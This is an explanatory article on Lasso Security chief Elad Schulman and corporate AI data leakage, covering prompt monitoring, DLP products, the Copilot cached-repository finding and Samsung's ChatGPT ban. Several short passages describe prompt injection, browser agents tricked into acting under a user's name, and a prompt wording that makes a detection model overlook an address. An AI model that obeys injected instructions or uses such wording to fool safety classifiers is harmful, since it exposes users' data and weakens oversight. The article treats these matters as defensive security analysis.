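# Elad Schulman on Generative AI Data Leakage and Shadow AI in Companies

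## Schulman's work and his account of how company data leaks

Generative AI tools such as ChatGPT produce text, code or images in response to a prompt, which is the text or file a user submits. The best-known tools run on their providers' computers, so an employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract sends that contract to another company. Security staff use the term data leakage when confidential information leaves an organisation's control like this, mostly by accident. Elad Schulman, chief executive of the Israeli company Lasso Security, has been warning businesses about it since 2023. He wants them to monitor and filter what employees send to AI tools rather than ban the tools outright.

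Schulman studied computer science and mathematics, began as a software developer and later became a manager at companies including HP and SAP. In 2017 he co-founded Segasec, which fought phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal people's passwords. The security company Mimecast bought it for $50 million. CTech's *The Wiz of GenAI security*, a December 2024 interview in the English edition of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, dates the sale to 2019. Black Hat's *Elad Schulman* (2024), a conference biography, dates it to 2020 and says he then ran brand protection at Mimecast. After that he invested in start-ups. In GlobalDots' *How to Secure AI Tools*, a podcast from early 2025, he recalled that when ChatGPT appeared he began writing chatbots in his kitchen and breaking them. In mid-2023 he persuaded a team of former Segasec employees to drop the product they were building and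 founded Lasso with them. Some business directories wrongly list him as head of IntSights, a different security company.

Lasso sells the remedy Schulman recommends, so his warnings are also marketing. It raised a $6 million seed round in November 2023 from investors including Samsung's venture arm, Samsung Next, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung backs $6M round for LLM cybersecurity startup Lasso Security* (2023). SiliconANGLE's *Lasso Security launches CPU-only AI guardrail, raises $30M* (2026) reports that another $30 million in September 2026 brought the total to more than $37 million, and lists BMW, eToro, Fiverr and the US Department of Homeland Security as customers. Mitchell (2026), in *Lasso launches AI guardrail LEAP & raises USD $30m*, adds Leonardo Defence and Kaufman Rossin. Lasso says its revenue grew by more than 500% in a year but does not disclose the amount. In December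 2024, CTech put its sales at nearly $1 million, though Schulman said "over seven figures" in the same interview.

### How a prompt leaves a company

The simplest way for company data to leak is through a web browser. An employee types a question into a chatbot's page and pastes in some text or attaches a file. The browser sends all of it to the provider's servers, where the model processes it and produces an answer. A programmer can also send data without pasting anything, because an assistant inside the code editor includes nearby code in its requests so that the model can make useful suggestions. Schulman described further routes to VentureBeat in November 2023, when Lasso launched. Writing aids such as Grammarly pass on what people write, and a company's own software can call a model directly without anyone typing a prompt.

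What happens to the prompt next depends on the provider and the contract. The provider may delete it soon after answering, or keep it for a time in the user's chat history or its own logs. It may also use the prompt to train later models. Schulman told GlobalDots that a company is then relying on its agreement with the provider, and that terms ruling out retention and training can be expensive. An employee on a free personal account usually has no such agreement.

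He also said in that podcast that once data reaches a model "you cannot undo it", and that nobody knows where it will turn up. This doesn't distinguish between data used to train a model and data the provider only stores. If the provider has trained a model on the data, the claim is close to right, since removing one document's influence from a finished model is hard. But the text turns up elsewhere only if the model has memorised it and another user draws it out. The provider can delete a stored copy, and many business contracts set a date for that. Until then, a break-in at the provider or a court order could expose the copy, and the customer has to trust the provider that the deletion took place. In both cases the employer loses direct control of the data when it is sent, and Schulman's argument that an alert after the event comes too late depends only on that loss.

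Shadow AI usually means AI tools that employees use for work without the approval or knowledge of their employer's IT or security staff. It overlaps with data leakage, but either can happen without the other. Someone who asks an unapproved chatbot for ten slogans is using shadow AI and probably leaks nothing. A payroll clerk who uploads the salary list to an approved chatbot, against the rules on what may go into it, is being careless with data but isn't using shadow AI. A list of approved tools addresses only the first case, and a company that checks only which tools people open won't notice the second.

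Schulman says a company should find out first which tools people use, then what they put into them. He told GlobalDots that every organisation Lasso works with discovers "dozens of tools" it did not know about. That is believable, but companies that hire a firm to look for unknown AI tools are not a random sample, and a count of tools does not show how much confidential material went into them.

### What employees send, in Schulman's telling

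Schulman gave his fullest account of the problem in a December 2024 interview with CTech. Asked whether innocent employees or outside attackers were the greater danger, he answered, "The main threat is often internal: employees unintentionally disclosing sensitive information." He said employees wanted to be more productive, which he called completely understandable, and did not wait for their employers to write a policy. In the GlobalDots podcast a few months later, he described the market as "running faster than the technology". The notes to *Secure Enterprise LLM/GenAI Adoption*, Hughes's podcast with Schulman, compare companies' trouble seeing and governing AI use with earlier waves of mobile phones, cloud computing and online software.

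His examples come from ordinary office work. People upload résumés full of personal details to ChatGPT. They also give it salary spreadsheets to graph, or sales contracts and client data to compare. Many paste in a draft email and ask for better phrasing before they send it. Most of these tasks do not require the sensitive information. A salary graph needs the numbers and perhaps the departments, but no names, and ChatGPT can improve a clumsy sentence without the client's identity. Employees send everything because that is quicker than taking things out, and because nothing in the chat window shows that the data is going to an outside provider.

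Schulman's examples are weak evidence because he named no company or date and did not say what happened to the data. He also told CTech that people who paste in email drafts are "sharing confidential information online", which sounds like publication, but the draft goes to one provider under that provider's terms. That may well breach a confidentiality clause or a privacy law, but it is very different from posting the text where anyone can read it.

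Schulman's claim that the main threat is internal is easier to defend on frequency than on damage. He told GlobalDots that employees enter something they should not in 13% of cases, a figure from Lasso's own customers. Attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, made up less than one percent of cases by his account. But he also said that a successful manipulation of a company's model could bring the company "to its knees". An attack may therefore do more damage than an everyday leak, so whether the main threat is internal depends on whether a company cares more about frequency or damage.

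### The Salesforce figure

Schulman told CTech that, according to a Salesforce survey, "nearly half of employees" had used tools like ChatGPT or Gemini for work without formal approval. This description fits the survey in Salesforce's *More than Half of Generative AI Adopters Use Unapproved Tools at Work*. The polling company YouGov ran it online in October 2023 with more than 14,000 full-time employees in 14 countries.

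Salesforce reported that 28% of workers were using generative AI at work, and that over half of those users did so without their employer's formal approval. TechRadar's *Many workers are using AI in the office without approval* gives the second figure as 55%. Since 55% of 28% is about 15%, roughly one worker in seven was using unapproved AI, less than a third of the share that Schulman gave. TechRadar made the same mistake of applying the 55% to all workers, so Schulman may have repeated an error that was already circulating.

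The real share had probably risen by the time he spoke, because the survey was then 14 months old and another 32% of workers had told YouGov that they expected to start using generative AI at work soon. But that is a guess, and the survey he cited does not support the figure of "nearly half of employees".

Many of the workers who used generative AI "without formal approval" may have broken no rule, because their employers had made none. In the same survey, 39% of workers said their employer held no strong opinion about generative AI, and nearly seven in ten had never been trained to use it safely. This fits fairly well with Schulman's account of staff using AI before their companies have set a policy. It gives less support to the idea that leaks are widespread, since the published results do not show how many people typed in anything confidential.

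### The Copilot and GitHub finding

Lasso's best-known research concerns a different kind of leak. GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in folders called repositories, which the owner can make public or private. In August 2024 Lasso's researchers saw a LinkedIn post alleging that OpenAI was exposing data from private repositories. They found that the repository in question had once been public, and that Microsoft's search engine Bing had indexed it then. ChatGPT, which used Bing for its searches, could not produce the contents and made up plausible ones. The researchers then found one of Lasso's own repositories in Bing, which someone had mistakenly left public for a short time. Microsoft's chatbot Copilot returned the repository's actual contents, apparently from a copy that Bing had saved.

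Lasso Security's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes how the company's team measured the problem. The team used a log of GitHub activity to list organisations' repositories that had been public at any point in 2024, then tried to open each one. If GitHub returned a "not found" error, the owner had deleted the repository or made it private, so the team searched Bing for saved copies and scanned any it found. It recovered material from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM, PayPal and Microsoft. The copies contained more than 300 passwords, keys and similar credentials, as well as the names of over 100 internal software packages. An attacker could publish a malicious package under one of those names in the hope that a company's systems would install it instead of the internal one.

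These totals count repositories with a saved copy in Bing, and Lasso does not report asking Copilot for each of them. Three hundred credentials across 20,580 repositories means that fewer than 2% of the repositories contained one, though the rest could contain other kinds of business secrets. Schulman told GlobalDots that the problem arises when an owner makes a repository public "for a split second". That resembles what happened to Lasso, but the method would also count a repository that had been public for years before its owner made it private.

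Lasso reported the issue to Microsoft in November 2024. By Lasso's account, Microsoft rated it as low severity and considered the caching behaviour acceptable, but still removed the links to saved pages from Bing and closed public access to the copies. Lasso's publications give different dates for the change. According to the research post, Microsoft acted within two weeks, while Lasso Security's *Lasso Uncovers Sensitive Private GitHub Repositories from Fortune 500 Companies* (2025), the press release of 26 February, puts the change in January 2025. Lasso reported that Copilot could still access the saved pages after people no longer could, although CTech's *Microsoft Copilot flaw exposes thousands of private GitHub repositories* describes the change as effectively preventing further exposure. On 14 January the researchers used Copilot to retrieve code from a deleted repository. The code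 belonged to a tool for bypassing the safeguards on Microsoft's AI services, and Microsoft was suing the group behind it.

The owners published the code themselves, on purpose or by mistake, a search engine copied it, and an AI assistant made the copy easy to find. Nobody pasted anything into a chatbot, so software that inspects employees' prompts would not have caught the leak. Lasso accordingly gave readers conventional security advice, which was to check that private repositories are private and to keep credentials out of GitHub. The finding supports one part of Schulman's account, that a company cannot count on recalling data once an outside system has a copy, but it is not evidence of how often employees leak data through prompts.

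### From chatbots to agents

In 2023 Lasso's pitch centred on employees using chatbots. SiliconANGLE's launch report described software that maps which AI tools each worker uses and asks the worker to replace sensitive details before sending a prompt. Protection for AI applications that companies build themselves was already part of the pitch, but less prominent.

That order changed during 2024. Lasso Security announced products for company-built applications in July and August, and Schulman later told GlobalDots that the third quarter of 2024 was the turning point, when many organisations began building on AI models. Such applications can also leak data inside the company, for instance when an internal chatbot with access to payroll files reveals everyone's pay to an employee who asks. In Security Magazine's *Agentic AI Is Everywhere* (2025), published in May, Schulman declared 2025 the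 year of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks themselves. By September he was warning, in the CTech opinion piece *AI browsers*, that an agent in a browser inherits access to every account its user is logged into, so an attacker who tricks it can act under the user's name.

Schulman returned to shadow AI in February 2026, when companies were discovering OpenClaw, an agent that employees were adopting on their own initiative. "OpenClaw is shadow AI with a broader blast radius," he said in a Lasso Security press release. An unapproved chatbot receives what a person chooses to give it, whereas an unapproved agent may have access to local files, passwords and connected services. A webinar he gave in May, Lasso Security's *Intent Under Control* (2026), described the change as one "from content risk to behavioral risk". Mitchell reports that in September, when Schulman announced Lasso's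 new funding and a product called LEAP, he said companies now needed security capable of "inspecting not only what agents say, but also what they do".

Schulman had something to sell with most of these shifts, and he often spoke in friendly venues. In April 2026 he discussed agents in *Fighting Fire with Fire to Secure Federal AI Agents* (2026), an episode of The GIST of Govt IT, a podcast from the technology supplier Swish Data, which had become an investor in Lasso by September. But companies were moving from chatbots to agents over these years, and a security vendor that ignored the move would have served its customers badly. Employees sharing spreadsheets with AI tools also remained a concern. In Mitchell's September article, the security chief of Kaufman Rossin praised Lasso for showing how the firm uses AI and for giving its professionals feedback as they work, much the same service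 that Lasso launched with in 2023.

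## The controls he recommends and whether older tools can do the same

Since 2023, Schulman has advised companies to take four steps in the same order. They should find out which AI tools people use, look at what goes into them, classify it, and stop the sensitive parts before they leave the company. He told VentureBeat that the first two steps were "the most basic advice" and would by themselves start a discussion about what the company needs to protect. He described all four steps in the GlobalDots podcast.

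Most of these controls are familiar to security staff. Data loss prevention (DLP) software detects sensitive data leaving an organisation and warns the user, logs the event or blocks the transfer. Companies used it on email and file transfers long before ChatGPT. Schulman says the older products can't do this for AI prompts, but several of their makers now sell features that do much of it.

### Finding the tools and reading the prompts

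A company can look for unapproved AI tools from inside the browser or from the network. An extension on each work computer compares the sites people visit with a list of known AI services. Lasso's researchers maintain a list of more than 8,000 entries, according to Lasso Security's *Safeguard your GenAI chatbot interactions*. A gateway, a server that the company routes its internet traffic through, can make the same comparison for programs other than the browser. Lasso Security's discovery screen shows usage counts for each AI provider and a timestamped log of each user's visits. This method misses tools too new or obscure to be listed, and a record of visits does not show what people typed.

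To do that, the software has to read the traffic. *Beyond the ban* (2025), from the network company Cloudflare, explains how its own DLP product does this. When a request reaches the gateway, the software recognises, for example, that the user is sending a prompt to ChatGPT. It then extracts the prompt, the answer and a conversation identifier so an investigator can reconstruct the whole exchange. Chat services use private, undocumented formats, so the vendor has to work out each one separately. It is easier for a browser extension to monitor websites because it can read the text in the page, but it can't see other programs on the computer.

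Programmers need another tool, because their coding assistants send code without anyone pasting it. Lasso Security's *Lasso for Developers* describes a code editor plug-in that masks outgoing sensitive data and checks the code that comes back for problems such as software packages the model has invented. The plug-in covers only editors where it is installed. Applications that a company builds itself need a gateway or a check in their own code.

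Lasso Security's *AI Usage Control* promises a history of all inputs, along with every policy decision and enforcement action. Schulman justifies looking this closely by arguing that a company with a written policy still doesn't know whether anyone follows it. But nobody can read thousands of prompts a day, so the records are of limited use until software sorts them.

### Three prompts and the detectors that catch them

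Schulman told GlobalDots that Lasso sorts prompts with several layers of detectors. Some, which he called "more basic and naive", use pattern matching to find data that has a fixed form. Others use machine learning or generative AI.

Suppose an employee pastes in 4111 1111 1111 1111, a card number that payment companies use for testing. A pattern matcher first looks for a run of digits of the right length. Microsoft's *Credit card number*, which describes one of the company's detectors, gives that length as 14 to 19 digits. The matcher then applies the Luhn check, which was designed to catch typing errors. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by ten. Here the doubled digits come to 22 and the others to 8, so the total is 30 and the number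 passes.

About one in ten random numbers of that length would also pass, so an order number can set off a false alarm. Products therefore look for supporting evidence near the number. Microsoft's *What the sensitive information types in SharePoint Server 2016 look for* describes an older detector that reports 85% confidence if it also finds, for example, a card-related keyword within 300 characters. The current Microsoft detector deliberately skips numbers reserved for testing, so an administrator who tries it with the number above may wrongly conclude that it is broken.

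If the prompt spells out the same number as "four one one one" and so on, the pattern matcher finds nothing because there are no digits. Schulman gave CTech this example of what existing products miss, and he is right about any detector that works only on digits. But it is not a very good example, because a short program could turn number words into digits before the check, and few people spell out a card number by accident. The most likely innocent case is the transcript of a phone call in which a customer read the number aloud. A language model can recognise the number in many languages without a special rule. Schulman said a capability for Japanese-speaking customers, which might once have taken six months to develop, would now probably take a week or two.

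The third prompt reads: "We're dropping the small model in March and putting its battery in the big one. Write a note to our dealers." Nothing in it has a fixed form. A keyword list catches the prompt only if it includes a listed word, such as a codename. Document fingerprinting, which compares text with known confidential files, can catch a copied passage but will probably miss a new description. Schulman's case for new detectors is much stronger for this prompt than for the card number.

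Lasso launched a tool for such prompts in May 2024. An administrator writes a rule in plain English, and an AI model applies it. SiliconANGLE's *Lasso Security brings contextual data protection to generative AI applications* (2024) gives the example of a rule that forbids human resources staff to discuss salaries. The tool would block a prompt about the company's wages or benefits even if it never used the word "salary", but would still allow discussion of pay based on public knowledge. Ophir Dror, Lasso's co-founder and chief product officer, called the problem "knowledge leak", as opposed to the leak of structured data such as card numbers. He promised "no more patterns", but Schulman's later description shows that Lasso kept pattern matching as one of its layers. That was sensible, because pattern matching takes little computing power and works well on card numbers.

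A language model can recognise a product plan, but it can't determine from the text whether the plan is secret. The prompt about the battery becomes harmless once the company announces the change, so somebody has to keep the rules current. A prompt's wording can also cause a model to make errors. Cloudflare says one of the models it uses, Llama3-70B, might fail to flag a customer's home address if the prompt ends by stating that this is not personal information. When the model fails to follow its instructions, Cloudflare's system can use the categories of similar past prompts instead. Lasso's plain-language rules also depend on a model's judgement, so they are open to the same kind of mistake.

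False alarms can outnumber real finds even when a detector is good. Say employees send 10,000 prompts a day, of which 100 contain something sensitive. A detector that catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 will raise 198 false alarms, so about two in three of the prompts it stops are harmless. For each false alarm, an employee has to rewrite a prompt and the security team may have to investigate. If false alarms are frequent, people stop reading the warnings. Lasso Security has advertised 99.8% accuracy without giving a method, but accuracy alone is a weak measure when most prompts are harmless, since a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate in this example.

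### Blocking, masking and deciding who may ask

Schulman told GlobalDots that "it is not enough just to alert", but this applies only to alerts that reach the security team after the data has left the company. A warning before the employee sends a prompt still leaves time to remove the sensitive part. Lasso offers such warnings, along with blocking and masking, which replaces sensitive details with placeholders before the prompt is sent.

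In his salary spreadsheet example, the software could mask identity numbers and email addresses before an employee uploads the file, or the company could forbid such uploads. Masking suits a task like the salary graph, but it protects people less well when the remaining columns identify them, as a finance chief's job title would. It doesn't protect the product plan, because the content itself is secret. In that case, the company has to block the prompt, allow it, or direct the employee to an AI service whose contract it trusts.

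The GlobalDots host also asked about a firm that had accidentally included its salary file in the data for its own model. Schulman recommended context-based access control (CBAC), Lasso's name for rules that set who may ask an AI system about a topic and who may receive the answer. Finance staff may ask about salaries, but someone from marketing or research who asks the same question is refused because "you do not need to know".

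File permissions should already prevent this, but they often don't. Many company chatbots search internal documents for relevant passages and give them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lasso Security's *Riding the RAG Trail* points out that shared drives commonly hold files that "Everyone" may open. A salary list in a forgotten folder is fairly safe while nobody knows about it, but a chatbot's search can find it as soon as someone asks about pay. A company could build a separate system for each department or label every document with its permitted readers, but Lasso considers both hard to maintain.

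CBAC checks the question and the answer instead. Dror explained in VentureBeat's *Lasso Security sets new standard in LLM safety with context-based access controls* that it checks who is asking, their role and whether they should get this answer. It learns from users' past behaviour and can connect to Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing staff accounts. The demonstration in Lasso Security's (2024) launch announcement reversed Schulman's example, with the software refusing to give a finance employee information from outside their department but giving it to someone in research and development.

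Such a system relies on judgement, so it will sometimes be wrong. For example, a marketing employee might ask what it would cost to replace the three most senior people on the team. A rule about salary questions could miss this, though the check on the answer might still catch it. Strict permissions are safer where they are practical, because if the chatbot can't open the salary file for marketing staff, no wording of the question will get the figures out of that file. Lasso itself recommends using CBAC on top of ordinary access controls.

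### The dispute over older tools

In December 2024, CTech suggested to Schulman that the big security companies did not seem worried. He replied that products from Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Check Point and others "aren't equipped to handle these new threats", even though the companies had announced product lines for them. He said that when he started, people told him conventional DLP or firewalls could deal with AI tools, but "in practice, they don't".

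Browser isolation is one answer to Schulman that doesn't require understanding language. It runs web pages on a remote server and shows the employee only the result, which lets the company control what enters the page. Cloudflare's *Should you ban employee use of AI?* argues that DLP combined with isolation should be able to stop employees pasting into any web application, and may also block uploads and some typing. Cloudflare also concedes that DLP does not guarantee protection. Blocking pasting would stop all three prompts above if the employee pasted them, however they were worded, but it would also stop someone pasting in a public press release to shorten it. A team that handles only patient records might accept that, but a company that wants its staff to use chatbots on real documents would lose most of the benefit.

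Other products are more selective. LayerX, a browser-security company, sells an extension that monitors what employees type into AI tools and can warn them or block a paste, according to a sponsored article on VentureBeat. This is very close to Lasso's product for employees. Purview, Microsoft's DLP product, can do something similar in the Edge browser. Microsoft gives instructions for stopping a finance team from typing customers' bank details into ChatGPT, Google Gemini or DeepSeek without restricting other teams. In a demonstration by Whitehouse, who publishes technical notes online, Edge checked each prompt before sending it, allowed an ordinary one and blocked one containing protected information. Microsoft's *Inline data security controls (DLP) for more unmanaged GenAI apps* (2025), a product roadmap entry, describes extending the checks on text and file uploads to more consumer AI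 apps and lists the feature as launched by February 2026.

The rule in Microsoft's instructions looks for account numbers with known formats, so it would not catch the product plan. Microsoft also has machine-learned classifiers for source code and software development files. But it describes how they perform on documents, and a two-sentence prompt gives a classifier much less text to analyze.

Cloudflare has come closer to what Schulman wants. The feature it introduced in August 2025 sorts prompts into topics such as source code, customer data and financial information. It also distinguishes prompts that contain personal details from prompts that ask for them. A company can let only its human resources staff ask for such details, which is much like Schulman's salary rule. In June 2026, Cloudflare announced in *Define custom topics for AI prompt protection* (2026) that customers could describe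 their own topics in plain language, such as "unreleased product roadmap details". A topic about a confidential merger would match a prompt that paraphrases the deal without using the word "merger". Lasso had offered plain-language rules two years earlier, but Schulman's objection that DLP can't understand context no longer holds for Cloudflare's product. Cloudflare's custom topics work with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity.

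Cloudflare also supports what Schulman said about 2024. It wrote that the chatbots' private formats had made prompts "incredibly difficult for existing security solutions to inspect", and that companies previously had to block a whole application to prevent misuse. Cloudflare was promoting a new feature, but as a DLP vendor it had little reason to exaggerate DLP's failings.

Nearly all of these descriptions come from the products' makers. They explain what each product is designed to detect, but include much less about how often it catches a paraphrased plan or blocks a harmless prompt. A buyer could measure both during a trial by running a few hundred of its own prompts through each product, with the sensitive details changed.

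The three companies Schulman named have each bought a security company since. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in April 2025, for more than $500 million according to SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025). Check Point bought Lakera for about $300 million, as Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* reports. Zscaler bought the browser-security company SquareX, according to Hogan Lovells (2026), the law firm that advised on the sale. SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and Cato Networks bought Aim Security, both Israeli rivals of Lasso. Akamai completed its purchase of LayerX in July for about $205 million (Akamai, 2026). CTech reported that Lasso received acquisition offers in 2025.

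Schulman had expected such purchases. In the December 2024 interview, he recalled asking George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, whether large companies or start-ups would solve the new problems. Kurtz answered that the big players "will have to catch up through acquisitions", and CrowdStrike later bought an AI security company. The purchases suggest that the large vendors did have gaps in 2024, but also make the same complaint less convincing now. However, Protect AI simulated attacks on AI applications, and Forrester lists Lakera as protection for models and agents, so neither purchase was mainly about employees who paste things into chatbots. SquareX and LayerX are closer to that problem. TechEdt's *Browser security becomes Akamai’s next AI control point with LayerX deal* reports that when Akamai announced the purchase, its executive Mani Sundaram justified it by saying customers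 were reporting that their existing controls "cannot see how employees are interacting with AI tools".

Lasso has moved towards the older products too. In 2023 Schulman told VentureBeat that Lasso was "not a mere feature" or a narrow tool like data loss prevention (DLP). Lasso now lists DLP as a core component of its product for employees, which also connects to systems from Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. A company that already pays for an up-to-date DLP product, and whose staff mostly use the big chatbots, should probably try that product's AI features before buying another. A specialist product makes more sense if staff use many lesser-known tools or the company runs its own AI applications.

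### Phones, personal accounts and built-in AI

None of these products can read a prompt that someone types on a personal phone over a mobile network. Company laptops can also bypass a gateway when employees use them on other networks. The Microsoft instructions apply only to devices that the employer manages, although Microsoft has announced some controls for other computers that use Edge for Business. A Purview policy set to block also prevents people from opening Firefox, or Chrome without Microsoft's extension, to stop them from avoiding the policy by switching browsers. This inconveniences anyone who needs Firefox for other work.

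Personal accounts on a work computer are easier to control, since Lasso's extension can restrict employees to the organisation's accounts. AI features inside other software are harder to control. If an approved document editor adds a "summarise" button, a list of AI websites may not reveal it, and blocking the editor's web address would disable the whole program. Cloudflare still listed embedded AI as future work in August 2025, and LayerX's *Buyer’s Guide For AI Data Security Solutions* names it as a source of blind spots. The software's maker has an advantage here. Microsoft can check prompts to its own Copilot and stop it from processing sensitive ones, according to Collab365's *Microsoft blocks sensitive data from Copilot prompts with new tool*.

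### Reading employees' prompts

Software that checks every prompt also reads those that are not the employer's concern, such as questions about an illness, a quarrel with a manager or a letter applying for another job. Lasso Security's listing for its browser extension, *Lasso for GenAI Chatbots*, declares that the extension handles personal communications, user activity and website content. Lasso also advertises reports that "spot high-risk users", so the monitoring covers individuals as well as data.

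Privacy and employment law in many countries limits how far employers may watch their staff, and keeping every prompt is harder to justify than keeping only those that broke a rule. A full log is also a security risk. If the software blocks a prompt containing a customer's card number but stores the prompt, an intruder or a curious administrator might find the number in the log. Cloudflare encrypts its prompt logs with a key the employer provides, so Cloudflare can't read them, but the employer still can. Schulman says little about any of this when he argues publicly for visibility. His first two steps would be easier to defend if companies told employees what they record, deleted the records after a short time and let few people see them.

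### The cost of checking everything

Checking a prompt with a large language model takes time and computing power, even if the prompt is harmless. Lasso says most companies therefore inspect only part of their AI traffic. In September 2026 it introduced LEAP, a detector that runs on ordinary processors without graphics chips. SiliconANGLE reports that LEAP returns a result in under five milliseconds in Lasso's own benchmarks. According to Mitchell, LEAP examines all the traffic first and passes the harder cases to a second system, RAPID, which uses a language model to apply rules written in plain language.

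Cloudflare, by comparison, expects its models to take up to about a second. An employee waiting for a chatbot's answer will hardly notice that. But a second per step adds minutes for an AI agent that takes several hundred steps, and Schulman talked about agents when he announced LEAP. For employees' prompts, it matters more whether LEAP recognises hard cases. If it classifies the note about the battery as ordinary office chat, RAPID never applies the rule that would have blocked the note.

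## The Samsung leak and the choice between banning and allowing AI tools

A company that bans AI tools altogether can avoid much of the monitoring Schulman recommends. Samsung Electronics banned them in May 2023, after employees put source code and a meeting transcript into ChatGPT. Schulman cites the case as an example of both a leak and a ban with drawbacks. Samsung kept the ban, with some exceptions, for about three years, then gave much of its workforce access to ChatGPT and two rival chatbots.

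### Three leaks in under 20 days

Samsung's chip division blocked ChatGPT at its sites until 11 March 2023, when it allowed access so staff could keep up with the technology. In *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, Jeong (2023) reported for the magazine Economist Korea that three employees had entered company information into ChatGPT within 20 days.

One employee got an error in a program that downloads data from a database of equipment measurements, so they pasted all the faulty source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. The third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, turned the recording into text with Clova, an app from the Korean internet company Naver, and then used ChatGPT to produce minutes. Another outside company's software had therefore probably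 processed the meeting before ChatGPT did.

The Samsung division had permitted ChatGPT, although the case is often described as shadow AI. It had told staff to be careful and not to enter private information, but three of them were careless. A search for unapproved tools, Schulman's first step, would not have flagged their use of ChatGPT, but inspecting their prompts might have. A filter that recognises source code would have had a good chance of catching the two programs. The transcript would have been harder to catch because its sensitivity depends on what people said in the meeting.

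Samsung's device division, which makes phones and home appliances, still barred ChatGPT at the time, and Jeong reported no leaks there. This is slight evidence in favour of bans, but Samsung would have had much more trouble noticing a leak from an employee's personal phone.

### The cap and the ban

Samsung first limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, roughly enough for 170 words of English or 340 characters of Korean. The cap made it tedious to paste in a whole program or a long transcript, so it suited the incidents Samsung had found.

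But a cap on prompt size doesn't stop employees from sending short pieces of sensitive information. A 16-character password takes up 16 bytes, and the two-sentence prompt about moving a battery to another model takes about 110. An employee can also split a 20-kilobyte file across about 20 prompts. The cap does, however, stop people from pasting in a long public document to summarise it.

Samsung also began investigating the employees and warned that it might block ChatGPT on its network if there was another leak. It told staff in a notice that it could not retrieve data once it was on an external server. Schulman later made a similar argument to GlobalDots.

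On 1 May, Samsung told staff in a memo that it was banning generative AI tools at work. Gordon (2023) reported in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* that breaches of the security policy could lead to dismissal. In a revised memo, Samsung said the ban was temporary. It also promised to build its own tools for translation and for summarising documents.

A Samsung official told Jeong that the three incidents were an internal matter and difficult to confirm, and the company did not respond to CIO Dive, a trade publication. The May memo mentioned an employee leaking data but gave no specifics. The details therefore come largely from Jeong's article, though Samsung's later actions make it credible.

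### What people added to the story

Jeong wrote that the code had gone to an American company as training data and that secrets entered this way could reach an unspecified number of people. CIO Dive, summarising the article, described this wider exposure as a fear about what might happen. Neither reported that anyone outside Samsung had obtained the code from ChatGPT, so neither supports the claim that Samsung's secrets became public. The claim that the code was used for training is also an inference, because OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on ChatGPT conversations but do not show that it trained on these.

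Other details have changed in the retelling. In 2026 the website Enterprise DNA described a single engineer who pasted in "proprietary chip design data". Jeong described three employees, none of whom had submitted a chip design. The leak he described was still serious, because code for finding defective equipment can be valuable to a competitor.

Schulman was more cautious, saying in the December 2024 interview with CTech that the uploads had raised concerns about "a potential intellectual property leak". He then used Samsung to illustrate his view that an outright ban "comes with significant drawbacks", because AI tools make people more productive. He had already told VentureBeat in November 2023 that blocking the technology was not sustainable. That article also mentions Samsung, but the reporter brought it up.

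The Samsung example only partly supports his argument. Schulman told CTech that Samsung developed its own language model during the ban to stay competitive and protect its data, so its employees lost access to ChatGPT but still had an AI tool. He also did not say how much the ban had reduced productivity. Samsung evidently saw some value in his approach, since its venture arm invested in Lasso about six months after the ban began.

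### Samsung opens up again

Samsung relaxed the ban before ending it. SamMobile, a site that covers the company, reported that Samsung Electronics and some affiliates had given employees access to ChatGPT under separate security procedures. Most of the use was in departments that work with AI technologies, with less in product development.

The wider change began with a trial in the device division. From April to May 2026, 2,500 employees tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House* (2026). The division made all three available to its staff on 12 June. Nam reported in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026) that Samsung would keep its in-house AI platform, Gauss, because it connects to the company's internal systems.

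Reports differ on the adoption of outside AI services in the chip division, where the 2023 leaks occurred. On 11 June Nam wrote that the division had not set a schedule for them. A day later, The Asia Business Daily's *Following Samsung, SK hynix to Adopt ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the division was already using Claude and would add ChatGPT that month and Gemini within the year. TechBriefly (2026) gives 12 June as the date for opening ChatGPT in both the chip and device divisions.

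OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026), published on 21 June, states most clearly who is covered. Samsung Electronics was to give ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to all its employees in Korea and to device division employees worldwide. That includes chip staff in Korea, but the announcement does not mention chip staff in other countries. OpenAI called the rollout one of its largest enterprise deployments.

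Samsung's safeguards are less clear. OpenAI lists data protection, user and access management, and security controls as features of ChatGPT Enterprise. Kim (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics rolls out external generative AI tools companywide* that Samsung was still writing rules for different jobs and building its security framework when the device division's rollout began. Song (2026) added in *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini* that Samsung was recruiting people to manage AI security and planned to strengthen its data controls. Those controls could include prompt filtering of the kind Schulman sells, but neither Song nor OpenAI mentions it.

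### What security chiefs and others recommend

The case for a ban was strongest in early 2023. OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Enterprise until that August, and security products had great difficulty reading prompts, as Cloudflare later acknowledged. A company that could not see or recover what its staff sent had good reason to wait. CIO Dive noted that OpenAI already offered better terms to businesses that connected their own software to its models, but they had to build that software first. A ban is also easy to explain, and it doesn't depend on software recognising a secret.

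Nojung Kwak, chief executive of the Korean chipmaker SK hynix, still defended tight restrictions in June 2026. At a meeting where employees asked for more access to outside models, he said the company would introduce outside AI gradually, "in areas unrelated to national core technologies", a legal category that South Korea protects against leaks abroad. According to The Asia Business Daily, SK hynix runs internal AI services on open-source models and was reviewing ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft's Copilot. If staff comply, limiting outside AI to non-core areas keeps the most valuable work away from outside providers, however a prompt is worded. But it could also deny better models to the engineers who might gain most from them.

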